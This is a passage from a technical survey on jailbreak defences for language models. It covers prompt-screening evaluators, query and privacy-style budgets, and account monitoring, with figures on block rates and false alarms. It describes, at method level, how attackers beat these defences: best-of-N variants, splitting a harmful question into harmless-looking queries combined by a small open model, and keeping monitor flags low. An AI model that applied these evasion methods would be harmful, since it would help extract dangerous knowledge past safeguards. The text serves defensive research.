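Another approach is to have a language model evaluate each prompt several times before the main model receives it. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defense, DATDP, designed to stop best-of-N attacks. In each evaluation, the model writes out its reasoning and then a "yes" or "no" on whether the prompt is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak attempt. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. DATDP blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which happens when more than a third of the answers are "yes", so the rule is stricter than a majority vote. The team used 25 evaluations with Llama 3 8B and five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose verdicts varied less.

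| Prompts tested | Blocked, Claude | Blocked, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 successful prompts published by Hughes and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 new prompts that had jailbroken Llama 3 8B | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1,590 random variants of harmful requests | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 159 harmful requests, unaltered | 100% | 98.7% |
| 250 ordinary prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

Llama 3 8B, used as an evaluator, blocked 998 of the 1,000 prompts that had made the same model give a harmful answer. A model can therefore be much better at recognizing an attack than at resisting it, which supports screening prompts separately from answering them. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the block rates are high because the attacker needs a prompt the main model can understand, and a prompt that is easy to understand is also easy to recognize as dangerous.

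They estimate that the defense makes best-of-N attacks about 500 times harder. This follows if the evaluator misses about one in 500 variants of every request, because the attacker then needs 500 times as many attempts. But five of the seven altered prompts that Claude missed came from just two of the 159 requests. For one of those two, a three-word demand for racist text, one of ten random variants got past both evaluators. The defense may make attacks with that request only about ten times harder, and attacks with most others much more than 500 times harder.

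The defense's randomness can also let a borderline prompt through. Four of the seven prompts that Claude missed had received one "yes" in five evaluations, so a second run might have blocked them. Similarly, some prompts that the defense blocked might pass on another try. If each evaluation has a 40% chance of returning "yes", a prompt has about a 34% chance of getting at most one "yes" in five evaluations and passing. With 25 evaluations, it would pass about 27% of the time. A defender could prevent this by storing the verdict for each prompt, though varying the prompt would still work.

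The attack prompts in these tests came from searches against models without the evaluator. An attacker who searched against the full system would keep only the variants that got past both the evaluator and the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest screening the model's answers as well. In a first test, an answer evaluator caught only 760 of 1,000 responses to successful jailbreak prompts, but it caught the responses to all three prompts from that set that the prompt evaluators had missed.

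Later tests of similar screens suggest that the block rates may not carry over to other attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SelfDefend, like DATDP, used a separate language model to judge each prompt. It blocked 81% to 82% of re-encoded prompts on each of the three smaller models, but about 20 of the 100 requests still got through within 100 attempts. SelfDefend made one fixed judgment per prompt and used different instructions from DATDP, so the result doesn't show how DATDP would perform against re-encoded requests.

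## Can a limit on queries restore the guarantee?

If each query has at most a small chance of getting past a defense, limiting the number of queries also limits the total risk. But a limit low enough to stop a persistent attacker would also shut out many honest users. The limit also works only if the defender can tell which queries to count together. Privacy researchers face the same problem with databases. They limit the total privacy loss allowed across all queries, which they call a privacy budget, and have worked out rules for enforcing it.

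### Filters and odometers

The usual composition rules require the analyst to fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. Nobody knows beforehand how many questions that will take, so no fixed ε covers the whole series. A jailbreak attacker who stops at the first success creates the same problem.

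Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for such cases. A privacy filter cuts off access before the privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, except with a small probability that the analyst chooses. A privacy odometer has no preset limit, but after every query it gives an upper bound on the loss so far.

Under the basic composition rule, both tools only have to add up the ε of each query. For the advanced rule, Rogers and colleagues show that putting the values used so far into its formula doesn't always give a valid bound. An odometer's readings must all be correct, because the analyst might stop just when the loss happens to be unusually high. The odometer must therefore sometimes report a slightly larger loss than the advanced rule would. A filter can match the advanced rule up to constant factors. Those factors were too large for practical use in 2016, but *Fully Adaptive Composition in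 Differential Privacy* (2022) presents filters that essentially match the rule.

### A budget of jailbreak attempts

The calculation is simpler for jailbreaks, because the attacker needs only one success and the risks of the individual queries roughly add up. If each query succeeds with probability at most p and the defender tolerates a total risk of β, the defender can allow about β/p queries. With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1%, that is 100 queries. Someone who uses a chatbot for work could send that many in a few days, and a program could send them in minutes.

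The limit also works when p differs between queries. The defender adds up the p of each query and stops answering before the sum exceeds β. But this requires an upper bound on p for every prompt, and the certificates described earlier provide one only for prompts close to one the model reliably refuses.

A stronger defense allows a larger budget. In the earlier example of a majority vote, each noisy copy of the attack prompt got a harmless answer 90% of the time. With β = 1%, the budgets would be:

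| Copies per query (n) | One query succeeds | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 6,800 | 68 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.4 million | 14,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 270 million | 2.7 million |

With 20 copies, few honest users would reach the limit. But if an attacker finds a prompt whose copies get a harmless answer only 40% of the time, a single attempt exceeds the budget.

Query limits based on measured success rates are much lower. In the coding test described earlier, Claude Opus 5 with probes let through 0.39% of the automated attacker's attempts. At that rate, keeping the risk of a successful attack within 1% would allow only two attempts. That test was deliberately harsh, but a limit ten times higher would still be unusable.

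A defender could avoid restricting honest users by counting only suspicious-looking prompts toward the limit. This helps against an attacker who repeatedly asks for something forbidden, but not against one who can carry out the attack without making forbidden requests.

### When each answer is harmless by itself

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of composition to harmful information. The attacker uses a small language model to split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones. The attacker then puts these to a more capable model in separate conversations and combines the answers, so the capable model never has to produce anything its developers prohibited.

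The test of the attack used 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Safety filters would have blocked every question if the attacker had asked it directly. The attack extracted more information than PAIR, a jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites a request, even though the filters screened both the questions and the answers.

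To measure what the attacker learns, the team compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the attack, b, with the confidence afterward, b′. The leakage is

b′ · ln(b′ / b).

If an attacker goes from a blind guess among four options (25%) to 90% confidence, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6 = 1.15. Multiplying by the final confidence, b′, keeps the measure from exaggerating small changes. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold increases, but the leakage is 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second.

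A defense satisfies a leakage limit of ε if no single query leaks more than ε on average, whatever the question and whichever of the attackers under consideration asks it. (This ε measures information about a harmful fact and is not the ε of differential privacy.) For N queries, Glukhov and colleagues state the bound

total leakage ≤ Nε + D,

where D measures how strongly the answers depend on each other once the facts are given.

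An example shows why the bound needs D. Suppose the attacker thinks a dangerous claim has a 10% chance of being true. The attacker asks two questions, and each gets "yes" half the time whether or not the claim is true. The two answers always differ if the claim is true and always agree if it is false. Either answer alone leaves the attacker's estimate at 10%, but with both, the attacker knows whether the claim is true.

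This example also shows that the theorem is wrong as printed. The average leakage about the dangerous claim is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. Each answer alone leaks nothing, and D is only 0.07 because its definition counts dependence only when the dangerous conclusion is true. The last step of the proof treats a sum over dangerous conclusions as if it covered all conclusions. The inequality holds if every term covers all conclusions. In the example, the total leakage is then 0.33 and the bound is 0.69. A defender can safely use this corrected version, but leakage of harmless knowledge then also counts against the budget.

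### The cost of a fixed leakage budget

To enforce a leakage limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose returning the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise an empty answer, which leaks nothing. If L is the most that any real answer could leak on average, choosing t = ε/L keeps the leakage of each query within ε.

Now suppose the defender wants to limit the total leakage over N queries to E. If the leakage from separate answers simply adds up, each query may leak at most E/N, so the chance of a real answer becomes

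t = E / (N · L).

Suppose the total leakage budget equals what one full answer leaks. Users then get a real answer 10% of the time if the defender plans for ten queries, and 1% of the time if the defender plans for a hundred. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that this probability can become quite low and make the model less useful to honest users.

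The expected number of real answers is N × t = E/L, which doesn't depend on N. The defender could get the same result without randomness by answering that many queries and then stopping. An honest user would probably prefer this, since the first answers would be reliable.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any defense of this kind can be. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot from the model only if what they want to know isn't part of the dangerous knowledge, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. For example, a student of infectious diseases needs many of the same facts as someone planning to spread one.

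The defender could try to limit queries only for users who seem malicious, but a prompt can be written to hide bad intentions. Tian and Tandon (2026) study this problem with information theory in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*. They find that combining a harmful request with harmless tasks can succeed where the direct request fails, though for several models the answers tended to stray further from the original aim as more tasks were added.

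### How quickly real privacy budgets run out

Several research systems use up a formal privacy budget as a language model answers questions. They protect private text, such as medical records, and don't limit harmful answers. But they show the drawbacks of a budget and what can happen when it runs out.

The most direct method adds up the ε of every token in an answer. For example, *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tests a defense that sometimes replaces the model's preferred token with another likely candidate. If there are ten candidates, the standard formula for this kind of noise gives a probability of e^ε / (e^ε + 9) that the preferred token is kept. This probability is only 23% at ε = 1 per token, which would make most text unreadable. At ε = 5 per token it is 94%, but a 200-token answer then has a total ε of 1,000.

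*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) presents PMixED, a system that uses the randomness language models already have. PMixED splits the private text into 80 parts and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2, a small model, on each part. For each new token, it picks a few copies at random and blends their predictions with those of a public model, so that no single part of the private text has much influence.

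PMixED's total privacy budget of ε = 8 covered 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text. The team measured quality by perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, so lower is better. The public model scored 38.6, PMixED 32.0 and a model without privacy protection 25.1. Spreading the same budget over 8,192 tokens raised PMixED's perplexity by only 1.6. The team still calls the query budget "perhaps the biggest limitation" of the system. Once the budget is used up, the operator must stop answering queries or accept a weaker guarantee with every further token.

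*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same team's next system, AdaPMixED, which produced nearly 100,000 tokens with an ε of 5.25. It calculates the actual privacy loss for each token instead of assuming the worst case, and uses only the public model when the private copies' predictions differ too much from the public model's. But the actual loss depends on the private text, so publishing the total, or even checking whether it has reached a limit, would reveal something about that text. The operator therefore can't use this total to enforce a strict budget.

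*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system that also deducts from the privacy budget only what each query used. The system generates several answers and chooses among them with noisy scores, which protects the data behind the scoring model. One version checks the candidates one at a time and stops when it accepts one. Stopping early uses less of the budget and leaves more for later queries.

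### Charging the document instead of the query

Other systems give each private document its own budget. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If every query counted against a single budget for the whole collection, useful answers could require a total ε of 1,000. The paper's system, MURAG, counts each query only against the budgets of the documents relevant to it. When a document's budget runs out, the system stops retrieving it but continues to answer from the others. This allowed hundreds of queries with a total ε of about 10.

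Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, use the same kind of filter for in-context learning, where the prompt contains examples of a task for the model to imitate. In their classification tests, each query used 40 private examples, and the system never reused them. At that rate, 20,000 examples would run out after 500 queries. The model saw the examples in ten groups and produced one vote per group, and the system added noise to the votes. At ε = 0.5, the noise was about as large as the number of votes, and accuracy fell on one of the two tests.

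The more often queries need a document, the sooner it becomes unavailable, so the system loses its most useful documents first. Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, calculates how quickly this happens in *From One Query to Many* (2026) when the system may use each document only once. If 1% of queries need a document, it has a 50% chance of still being available after about 70 queries. If 25% of queries need it, it reaches that point in fewer than three.

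The privacy budgets are also large. Zhang found that papers choose an ε of 10 because the methods start to work there, not because any application calls for it. In tests at ε = 10, attackers trying to tell whether a document was in the collection did no better than chance, but the guarantee would have allowed them to succeed almost every time.

A jailbreak defense could copy the per-document budget by giving each dangerous topic its own limit, shared by all users. After a certain number of risky answers about a topic, the model would stop discussing it with anyone, so an attacker would gain nothing from opening more accounts. But popular topics would quickly become unavailable, as popular documents do, and anyone could block a topic for everyone else by asking about it repeatedly.

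### Paying once, or starting again

A system can keep privacy loss from accumulating across queries by using its whole privacy budget before the first one. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a system that computes noisy averages from its private examples once and never uses the examples again. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the system can then answer unlimited queries with no further privacy loss.

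The closest equivalent for jailbreaks would be to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model before release, so that repeated queries could not extract it. This is hard to do thoroughly. Glukhov and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge, and their attack worked about as well on it as on the original.

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests replacing the private examples after a certain number of queries. This is a legitimate reset because the old examples stop leaking and each new one starts with an unused privacy budget. Renewing a user's allowance of jailbreak attempts each month does not reset the risk, which keeps growing because the attacker gets more attempts at the same harmful information.

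### Whose budget is it?

In the usual privacy setting, everyone who queries the data shares one budget. Online services more often set limits per account. The table shows the effect of different limits over a year, assuming each attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴ and the attacker uses every attempt allowed.

| Limit | Attempts in a year | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in total, one account | 100 | 1% |
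| 100 per month, one account | 1,200 | 11% |
| 100 per day, one account | 36,500 | 97% |
| 100 in total, on each of 100 accounts | 10,000 | 63% |

A hundred people who have never met can produce the same total as the one person with 100 accounts in the last row. If the harm comes from information that can spread, one success among them is enough. The defender would then have to count all attackers' attempts together, which means counting everyone's queries, since nobody knows who the attackers are. A service with a million users who each send ten prompts a day would need a p of one in a billion to keep the total risk below 1% for a single day.

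A limit per account makes more sense when each attacker can do only limited harm, for example by getting help with one fraudulent email. Even then, the limit has to apply to each person, not just each account. Privacy researchers have a similar problem when one person has several documents in a collection. Zhang points out that if a patient has 20 records and each has an ε of 10, the general rule guarantees only an ε of 200 for the patient.

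### Rate limits and similar prompts

A rate limit caps the number of queries per minute, day or month. It slows the attacker down but, as the table shows, doesn't cap the total risk. At 100 attempts a day, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes more than three months from one account. The delay helps only if the defender uses it to notice the attack or fix the weakness.

A low limit on queries does little against an attack that needs only a few. The early version of Glukhov and colleagues' experiment capped the number of questions, and a typical attack used about six. A budget of 100 queries would allow 16 such attacks.

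To avoid blocking honest users, a defender could count only prompts that resemble earlier ones from the same account. Someone who sends a hundred versions of one request would soon reach the limit, while questions about different things would add almost nothing to the count.

It is hard to decide which queries count as similar. An exact comparison would miss even scrambled copies of one request, as in the earlier normalization experiment. A looser comparison would flag more variants, but also more honest users. People rephrase a question when the first answer disappoints them, and companies send the same template thousands of times with different customer data. A similarity check is most reliable for exact repeats, but storing the verdict for each prompt already handles those.

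### Watching the account

Account-level monitoring looks for signs of an attack across all of a user's queries and can end with the suspension of the account.

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the account closed. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) · d).

With p = 10⁻⁴ and d = 1%, the attacker's chance of success is about 1%, the same as with a fixed limit of 100 attempts. The advantage over a fixed limit is that honest users lose access only if the monitor mistakes them for attackers.

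Such mistakes add up over many prompts, just as an attacker's attempts do. If the monitor wrongly closes an account once in 100,000 honest prompts, a user who sends 10,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of losing the account. At one in 10,000, the chance is 63%. To match the protection of the 100-attempt limit without shutting out many heavy users, the monitor has to be more than a thousand times as likely to close an account after an attack prompt as after an honest one.

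Existing screens are not that precise. The version of DATDP that used Llama 3 8B flagged one of 250 ordinary prompts. That sample is too small to give an accurate rate, but if the true rate were 0.4%, a third of honest users would get at least one flag within 100 prompts. If accounts were closed only after three flags, about 0.8% of honest users would lose theirs within 100 prompts, but 76% would within 1,000.

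Attackers can cause fewer flags than that. The early experiment by Glukhov and colleagues counted how often a safety filter flagged a question or answer during each attack:

| Attack | Model used by the attacker | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-looking questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Harmless-looking questions | Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.30 |
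| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 1.15 | 2.07 |

An average of 0.03 flags per attack means that at least 97% of those attacks caused none. With about six questions per attack, that is roughly one flag per 200 questions, close to the rate at which DATDP flagged ordinary prompts. The two filters are different, so the comparison is rough, but a monitor that only counted flags would have trouble telling such an attacker from an ordinary user. It would do better against PAIR, especially when the attacker used the Mistral model.

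Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the honest accounts. It flags 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. Closing every flagged account would be unfair to thousands of people, and reviewing the accounts by hand takes staff time and requires reading private conversations.

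All of these measures require someone to control the user's access to the model. But anyone can download an open-weight model, query it without limit, and remove the noise, the filters and the query counter. An attacker can also combine an open model with one that a company controls, as in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, where a small open model wrote the questions and assembled the answers. The company's query limit can restrict only the part of such an attack that uses its own model.
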